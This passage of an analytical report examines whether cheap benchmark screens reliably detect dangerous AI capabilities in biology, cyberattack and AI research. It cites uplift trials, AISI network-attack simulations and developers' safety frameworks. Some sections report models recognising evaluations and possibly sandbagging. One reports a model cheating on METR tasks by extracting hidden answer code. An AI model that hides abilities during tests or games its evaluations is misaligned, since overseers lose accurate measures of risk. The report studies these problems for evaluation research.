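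Hong and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were about equally likely to order the right ones.

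The novices may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, since the best model working alone usually beat novices using models. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 60.5% and assisted novices 42.2%. In the laboratory, participants who used models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

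How a developer should respond depends on which explanation is right. If benchmarks measure knowledge that novices cannot apply, the developer may have room to raise its trigger score. If the novices used the models badly, a more skilled user could get more out of the same model, so the high score was a valid warning.

Uplift also depends on what people can do without the model, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on every set except a virus-design challenge, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so a model may have had little to add. The result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. But Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more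 helpful than any single model.

### Cyberattack: short tasks and a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short tasks, in which they exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It also runs The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The simulation is much closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, because the model has to link many steps together. But programs can score both tests, so the simulation is not the kind of deep assessment that specialists carry out by hand.

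Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The easier short tasks gave little sign of that lead. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, but the trade publication UC Today noted that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored in a similar range. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. From these scores, a developer would have known that the model was very capable but could not have predicted that it would finish the attack.

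By May, scores on the longest of the short tasks did identify the models that could complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both had near-perfect scores on the six short tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Those scores were too close to the maximum to show which model was the better attacker. Ten attempts each were also too few to show this, since two equally capable models with success rates near one half would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

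AISI found a clearer disagreement when it tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two of these models looked closer to the frontier on 70 short tasks than in the simulated attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse in the attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out. AISI gives the attack results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

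Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is the most useful case for judging a low score. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on the same simulated attack and on ExploitBench, the benchmark on which OpenAI's Astra later scored 100%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached step 17 of the attack on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and reached step 11, so the benchmark ranked the two models in the same order as the simulated attack did.

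However, Kimi K3's result on the most serious ExploitBench outcome, arbitrary code execution, was misleading. This outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

### AI research: good engineering, rejected papers

Most automated tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a number that a program can check, such as the speed at which a small language model trains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. To test whether agents could also answer open questions, the team used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. Claude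 Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

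The research was poor. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but committed to a method after five. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the team gave it one of the questions.

This comparison is less direct than the ones in biology and cyberattack, because the agents that beat experts on automated tests were not the ones that wrote the rejected papers. It shows that an agent can have the skills that such tests measure and still fail at open-ended research. How much that failure reassures a developer depends on how far frontier development relies on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined metrics, which Kirgis and colleagues do not know. If it relies mostly on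 improving metrics, an automated benchmark may measure the dangerous capability more closely than a conference review does.

In the same study, the agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, a cheap substitute for the expert graders. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This is some evidence against the worry that the experts were harsh because they knew an AI had written the papers or because they preferred their own answers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

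The table brings the cases together.

| Source and models | Cheap test | More demanding test | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: leading models of mid-2025 | High scores on biology benchmarks | 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% without completed the core laboratory tasks | Scores suggested more help than the trial detected |
| Zhang and colleagues: similar models | High scores on some of the same benchmarks | Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Broad agreement, but novices usually did worse than the best model alone |
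| AISI, April 2026: Mythos Preview | Similar to rivals on apprentice-level tasks | First to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts | Easier tasks hid its lead |
| AISI, May 2026: newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Near 100% on the longest short tasks | Finished the attack in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts | Agreement |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | Level with the older Opus 4.5 | Short tasks overstated its ability |
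| AISI: DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Short tasks overstated its ability |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | No arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks | Finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts | A zero did not rule out success |
| Kirgis and colleagues: Opus 4.8 | Engineering work completed, in place of a benchmark score | Grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 | Engineering skill overstated research ability |

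### Why the cases are hard to combine

Ideally, one study would give many models the same cheap test and the same deep assessment, then calculate how closely the results agreed. *UXBench* (2026) does this for user interface review, a field with no dangerous capabilities. It compares automated scores for eight models with ratings from experts who did not know which model they were judging. The two broadly agree, but with only eight models, *UXBench* treats close rankings as suggestive.

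Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation between two tests precisely. If the correlation across eight models were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.94, so the tests could be almost interchangeable or unrelated. With 30 models, the interval would narrow to 0.45 to 0.85, but no developer is likely to put that many through a laboratory trial.

Pooling the existing cases would not solve this, because they cover different domains and involve models from different points in about a year of rapid progress. The laboratory trial alone spanned more than one model generation. Its participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before it ended, so their results do not correspond to any one model's benchmark score.

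The laboratory trial was also too small to give a precise answer. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With so few people succeeding, researchers would need about 315 participants in each group to raise that chance to 80%, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Measures of partial progress, such as the 22 laboratory steps, could give more information from the same number of people, but a developer would then have to decide how dangerous it is for a novice to get halfway.

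Finally, testers often try harder to bring out a model's abilities in one tier than in the other. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, but allows 100 million in the simulated attack. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including those for cyberattack, and newer models usually reached higher scores when they had a large budget. A screen with a fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last, even if it agreed well with the deep assessment when the developer first compared them.

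In biology, results also depend on the person using the model. The best model alone usually did better than assisted novices, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found the questions posted online, which may account for part of their advantage. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model's own score is the most a person could achieve with its help.

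### Does a low score rule a danger out?

A screen only has to flag dangerous models, not predict how much they will help someone. The gap Hong and colleagues found between benchmarks and laboratory work is therefore a reason to doubt that a flagged model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that an unflagged model is safe.

Testing that assurance would require models with low scores, which the biology studies left out. Hong and colleagues picked models with high scores, and Zhang and colleagues gave their novices leading models. These were sensible choices, since both teams wanted to know how much help was available at the time. But they create the same problem as verification bias, because nobody has checked the low-scoring models, where a screen's misses would be found. Even a strong correlation across many models would not rule out a dangerous model with a low score.

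The evidence on cyberattacks is a little better. In May 2026, the models that finished AISI's simulated attack also scored highest on the longest of the short tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the leading models on both tests. None of these cases is a clear miss by the short-task screen.

Kimi K3 comes closest to one. A developer that took its zero for arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench as proof that it could not carry out an attack on its own would have been wrong. The mistake would lie mainly in using ExploitBench, which tests attacks on V8, a well-defended part of Google's Chrome browser, to rule out that ability. The simulated network was weakly defended, with no one watching for intruders and a route through it that its designers had deliberately included. A model could get through it without being able to break into a modern browser.

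The overall ExploitBench score would have been a better guide. A trigger score of 30% would have flagged Kimi K3, which scored 32%, but not GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. However, a developer has to choose a trigger score before seeing how the models do, and it is easy to find one that works for two models afterward.

The simulated attack can also give false reassurance. AISI and CAISI learned that Kimi K3 could finish it because they made ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is one in ten, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time.

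Checking low-scoring models would take much more work in a laboratory trial than in an existing cyberattack simulation. A trial could include a third group of novices who used a model that had scored low on the automated screen. Judging by METR's account of the trial, adding a model is fairly simple once participants are in place, but with success rates as low as those Hong and colleagues saw, the group would need hundreds of people to show much. In cyberattack, most of the work goes into building the simulation. By AISI's figures, a full-length run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost less than $1,000. A developer that had such a simulation could afford to run it on every model that scored low on its short tasks, and would soon learn how often those models were capable after all.

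## Why might a capable model score low on a screen?

A screen gives a false all-clear when a model scores lower than its abilities warrant. The developer may have given the model too little help or computing time. The test may mark right answers as wrong or measure the wrong skill. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Even an accurate score can become too low once people find better ways to use the model.

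### Refusals, tools and computing time

The simplest reason is that the model refuses to answer. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and automated benchmark grading usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model could answer 75% of the questions but refuses 30% of them regardless of difficulty, it scores about 53%, below the 60% trigger in the earlier example. An attacker who bypassed the refusals could still get correct answers to the full 75%. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may require building a separate variant.

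Poor tools have a similar effect. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task it may lose track of what it has already tried. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI gave models a tool that let them keep track of more of their history within that limit, which allowed them to make use of budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt.

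A capable model can score low because evaluators give it too few tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

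A small token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network until it had at least 30 million tokens. A developer that stops every attempt at 2.5 million will therefore record failures on the tasks that most resemble a real attack, even if the model could complete them with a larger budget.

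An attacker needs money to lift this limit. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in simulated attacks by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

Extra computation improves scores on some tests but not others. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A small budget is therefore a more serious flaw in a cyberattack screen than in a set of biology questions.

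To check whether a small token budget is holding down a score, evaluators usually test at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising at the largest. An attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost around $10,000, which is cheap compared with a laboratory trial.

### Anthropic's argument from distance

Weak elicitation may be harmless if a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic relied on this argument in October 2024, when it replaced its first policy and reviewed how well it had followed it. It reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

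A critic doubted this in a public online discussion. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The critic also thought a crossing was unlikely. Anthropic had made much the same argument when it announced the new policy, writing that its methodology "still showed we were sufficiently far from the thresholds".

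The difficulty is that Anthropic had measured the distance with the under-elicited tests. Let m be the measured score, T the score expected of a model at the threshold, and g the largest plausible gain from better elicitation. The argument holds only if:

g < T − m

Weak elicitation lowers m, which makes the gap on the right look wider by the amount the tests missed. A wide gap is reassuring only if the developer has independent evidence that g is small.

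Anthropic had little evidence of that kind. Its old policy had called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. The conclusion was probably right for the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. But seven months later, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a CBRN threshold, so a comfortable distance from a threshold can disappear within months.

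Later measurements show how large g can be. AISI estimated that the leading models could complete cyberattack tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. If a developer had set a threshold at 10 hours, the models would have been a factor of five below it with the smaller budget but above it with the larger one.

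A sevenfold gain is about 2.8 doublings. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget, so changing one setting produced a gain equal to about 13 months of progress.

Newer models gain more from extra computation, so a developer has to measure g again for each generation. This requires testing at least one recent model with both the ordinary screen and the strongest elicitation the developer can manage. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for such experiments.

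### Faulty tests

Even with good elicitation, a capable model can score low if the test marks correct work as wrong. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, to track progress under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138.

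The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the problem never mentioned. In one case, the marking program tried to load a function called "get_annotation". A model that fixed the software correctly would still fail if it had given its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the test itself may have caused much of what looked like a limit on their ability.

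Models did pass some of the faulty problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes. Such contamination raises scores, so it mostly causes false alarms. But if a developer sets its trigger just above the inflated scores of older, harmless models, a dangerous model that has never seen the answers may score below it and be missed.

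OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well. Some reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete one can pass. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so the leading model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Because these faults can lower or raise a score, a developer cannot correct it simply by adding points for the broken tasks.

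To find broken tasks, a tester has to inspect them, starting with those the model failed if the concern is missing a capable model. AI models now reduce the work this takes. OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from 731, then had AI agents and engineers examine those. The engineers found 249 broken tasks and the agents found 200, so the agents alone would have left some faults in place.

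### Tests of the wrong skill

Even a flawless test can miss a danger if it measures a different skill from the one that makes the model dangerous. Most thresholds can be reached in more than one way. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, for instance, covers a model that finds and exploits new flaws in many well-defended systems, or one that devises and carries out a novel attack strategy given only a high-level goal. A benchmark of software exploits mainly tests the first ability. Kimi K3 failed every attempt at arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench and then finished a simulated network attack, which shows that a model can do badly at one kind of task and well at the other.

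OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators for chemistry, which carries a similar risk because a model that improved mainly in chemistry could stay below the trigger.

Uneven progress makes it more likely that a capable model will score low on a screen. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A small screen that happens to consist of such tasks would make a more capable model look weaker.

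Suppose there are four routes to a certain harm, and a dangerous model is equally likely to be strong on any one of them. If the screen covers three routes and flags 95% of the models that are strong on those, its overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, even though the developer would see nothing wrong with any of the three tests.

Evaluators can counter this by mapping the routes first, testing each one, and flagging a model that reaches the trigger on any of them. Averaging the scores would let three weak results hide a strong one. However, flagging a model on any one result produces more false alarms. If each of four tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and their errors are independent, the four together will wrongly flag about 19%.

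### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations and coding sessions. Given one of each, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

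Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model then performs worse, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That assessment concerned how the model behaves, and a model that behaves better when observed does not necessarily hide its skills.

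Asking a model whether it recognised a test is unreliable. As Li and colleagues point out, their method assumes that models answer honestly, and a model that concealed its abilities might also conceal that it had recognised the test. A developer can instead examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied.

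Developers may also be able to counteract the effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Because the researchers had created the habit themselves, the result is weaker evidence that the method would work on a habit nobody knows about.

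If a model sandbags, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Such a bound is hard to set because the developer has only the suspect score to work from.

### Models that cheat

Cheating normally makes a score too high, but correcting for it can make the score too low. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

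METR normally counts an attempt that ends in cheating as a failure, though such an attempt does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. The last column of the table applies the 14-hour trigger calculated earlier for a 40-hour threshold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range | Result with a 14-hour trigger |
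|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not flagged |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Flagged |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Flagged |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle range is so wide. Only the usual rule gave an estimate below the trigger. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that this estimate put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

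METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, but an argument from the trend would fail for a model whose capabilities were unusually far above it, which is one of the things a screen is supposed to detect.

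An evaluator can close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may help. Until then, a developer should use the highest plausible estimate to decide whether a deep assessment is needed. In a cyberattack screen, the developer should also read the cheating attempts, since breaking into the test environment may be the skill the screen is meant to detect.

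### Changes after the screen

A model's abilities can grow after testing even if its developer never retrains it. Customers connect it to new tools, fine-tune it on specialised material or find better ways to prompt it. OpenAI tries to anticipate some of this by matching its elicitation to the access people will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, it fine-tunes the model during testing.

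Running many copies is another way to get more from the same model. If one agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a developer that makes ten attempts will most likely see ten failures. A hundred independent agents would have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The real figure would probably be lower because copies of one model share its weaknesses. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a working exploit and much harder for a laboratory protocol. Agents that divide up a task and share what they learn may do better than this calculation suggests, and a test of a single agent would not measure that.

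Falling prices have the same effect. AISI notes that as the cost per token drops, more people can afford larger budgets. An attack that was too expensive when the developer ran its screen may become affordable a year later with the same model.

### When a lower bound ends the testing

When a test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, a score above the trigger is a good reason to investigate, but a score below it does not by itself show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI treats its own results as lower bounds, yet it may end testing after a low score.

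Stopping there is safe only if the trigger is low enough to cover everything the screen may have missed, as well as the safety margin for later progress. Several small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a dangerous model could solve 80% of the tasks in a screen. If it refuses 10% of them, faulty tests reject 10% of its correct solutions, and the token limit cuts off 15% of the rest, its score is:

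0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 55%

A trigger of 60% would miss this model, although a developer might have dismissed each of the three problems as minor.

A developer can measure some of the capability that a screen misses by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, inspecting the failed items and raising the budget. It cannot measure what the screen misses because the developer overlooked a route to harm or because a technique has not been invented yet. Lowering the threshold for a deep assessment is little help against an overlooked route, because the screen may test skills that barely predict the ones that route requires. Deep assessments of some low-scoring models are more likely to find the route, provided that the experts use different methods from the screen.

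If a screen misses a dangerous capability, the error can also affect later versions of the model. OpenAI ordinarily exempts compressed or fine-tuned versions from additional safety measures, so it may release several of them based on the same wrong result.

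## When do judgements that a domain is safe to skip go out of date?

A finding that a company's models are far from a threshold in some domain becomes less reliable as the models improve, even if it was correct when it was made. If the company has stopped testing that domain closely, it may not notice when the finding stops being true.

If tests of one generation of models show little ability in a domain, the developer may sensibly move its experts to other work and give the next generation a short automated test or none. Few results could then contradict the original finding. After several releases, the finding can seem well established because nobody has reported a problem, even though all the evidence comes from old models. The developer also has little reason to write harder tests for the domain, so anyone who retests the domain may have to start with outdated ones.

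A developer that has judged a domain safe to skip should grow less confident in that judgement over time. Its confidence should fall faster if the threshold was close or if models are improving quickly, so the developer can use these two factors to estimate in advance when the judgement should expire.

### Calculating an expiry date

The best estimate of how long models will take to reach the threshold is M × d, where M is the margin, measured as the number of times a model's capability must double to reach the threshold, and d is the doubling time. For example, if capability is at one-eighth of the threshold and doubles every four months, three doublings remain and the estimate is 12 months.

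Waiting 12 months would be a mistake, because by then there is a 50% chance that the models are already over. In the earlier example, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above 5%. To find out when the probability reaches that level, the developer also needs to know how uncertain the margin is. If the error in M follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s doublings, the probability that models are over the threshold after t months is:

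p(t) = Φ((t/d − M) / s)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The table uses M = 3, d = 4 months and s = 1. Setting s = 1 means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true margin is within a factor of two of the estimate.

| Months since the judgement | Doublings since then | Probability of being over the threshold |
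|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 9 | 2.25 | 23% |
| 12 | 3 | 50% |

The probability reaches 5% when the models are 1.645 standard deviations short of the best-estimate crossing:

expiry = d × (M − 1.645s) = 4 × (3 − 1.645) ≈ 5.4 months

The judgement therefore expires in less than half the time given by the best estimate. For a more severe harm, with a decision threshold of 0.1%, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.09, so the judgement expires even sooner.

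| Margin | Best estimate of the crossing | Expiry at 5% | Expiry at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8 months | 1.4 months | Already expired |
| 8 times | 12 months | 5.4 months | Already expired |
| 16 times | 16 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 64 times | 24 months | 17.4 months | 11.6 months |

Doubling the margin makes the judgement last only one doubling time longer, so even a very wide margin does not last long. Better measurement helps almost as much as doubling the margin. If the developer halved its uncertainty about an eightfold margin, the judgement would last 8.7 months instead of 5.4.

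Evaluators can renew the judgement with a cheap screen. If the screen from the 20-pair example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80) raised no flag at six months, the probability would fall from 6.7% to about 0.9%. Repeating the same screen every few months gives less reassurance each time, because a flaw that makes it miss the capability once will probably make it miss again.

The formula assumes steady growth, so a developer should stop relying on the judgement as soon as it adopts a new training method, even if the calculated expiry date hasn't passed. It should also move that date earlier by the time it needs to prepare safeguards. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI starts preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

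Developers can also have a judgement expire when a specific event occurs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did this for AI research. As long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out. Once a model could, the company would start testing for the full threshold. This makes the judgement easier to check, though the range from two to eight hours spans two doublings of task length, or about eight months of progress if that length doubles every four months.

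OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a general expiry rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons may no longer hold. The framework does not set a deadline for checking those conditions.

### Cyberattack

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, though it expected this to change soon. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity ten months later, in February 2026, and found that Astra had reached the Critical level that September.

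AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyberattack tasks allows a rough estimate of the margin. Ten months is about two doublings, so the models of April 2025 would have been at roughly a quarter of the High level. If the uncertainty is the same as in the example, a judgement with that margin expires in about two months. This estimate relies on hindsight and assumes that OpenAI's models crossed the threshold in the month it applied the label, but it suggests that a statement made in April needed checking by the summer.

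The next margin was narrower. The Critical finding came seven months after the first High model, a gap that corresponds to less than a threefold increase at AISI's rate. A developer that starts planning for the upper threshold only after reaching the lower one may have very little time to do it.

OpenAI noticed both changes because it kept testing for cybersecurity capabilities even while it believed that its models were not dangerous in that domain. Cybersecurity was one of its Tracked Categories, so every covered model took the automated tests, which could show that the April judgement had gone out of date.

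Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold for it. Anthropic said it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards to require, and that defenders might benefit from the same abilities. It promised to consult experts and to test models before or after release, and hoped to publish updates about every six months.

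The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has no cyberattack threshold. Two of the four rows in its table of thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. Yet three months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack.

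Anthropic's models therefore underwent demanding cyberattack tests, although the policy set no threshold at which a result would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic could still respond to a worrying score, but outsiders had no stated level to judge its response against.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as a risk category. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model reached the category's Critical level if it could produce content convincing enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

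OpenAI's two main reasons were that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI would instead rely on rules against political manipulation, research on how its models influence people, and investigations of misuse after release.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted several critics of the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said it ignored the greater danger to children and people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended it, saying persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

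The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society would have to deal with many of the problems, but did not think it could cope with a model at the old Critical level. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that are immediate or that nobody can remedy. Mowshowitz objected that persuasion could be irreversible because the people affected would no longer want to reverse it.

OpenAI's reasons for skipping persuasion concerned the type of harm and where it should be dealt with. It did not claim that its models were poor persuaders, so the decision had no margin below a danger threshold from which to estimate when it would go out of date. A company could apply the same reasons to every later model, however persuasive, unless it also named a finding that would reopen the question.

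Other developers reached different conclusions. Anthropic left persuasion out of its May 2025 commitments because it thought the capability was not well enough understood. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, building on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. OpenAI included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but called its approach exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the document's other three risks, but not yet for manipulation.

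A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

These results weaken the argument that persuasion is too vague to measure, since the researchers compared AI systems with skilled people on a concrete outcome. A developer might still struggle to run such a study in the few weeks before a release. The results fall well short of OpenAI's old Critical level, because persuading someone to donate is much easier than getting almost anyone to act against their own interests. They also don't show that persuasion could cause thousands of deaths, so OpenAI could accept them and still exclude the category. But they are good evidence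 that a developer should no longer assume its models are less persuasive than human experts.

### Nuclear weapons and autonomy

In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, areas that it studies but does not measure for every covered model. It argued that building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI repeated this reasoning almost word for word in May 2026.

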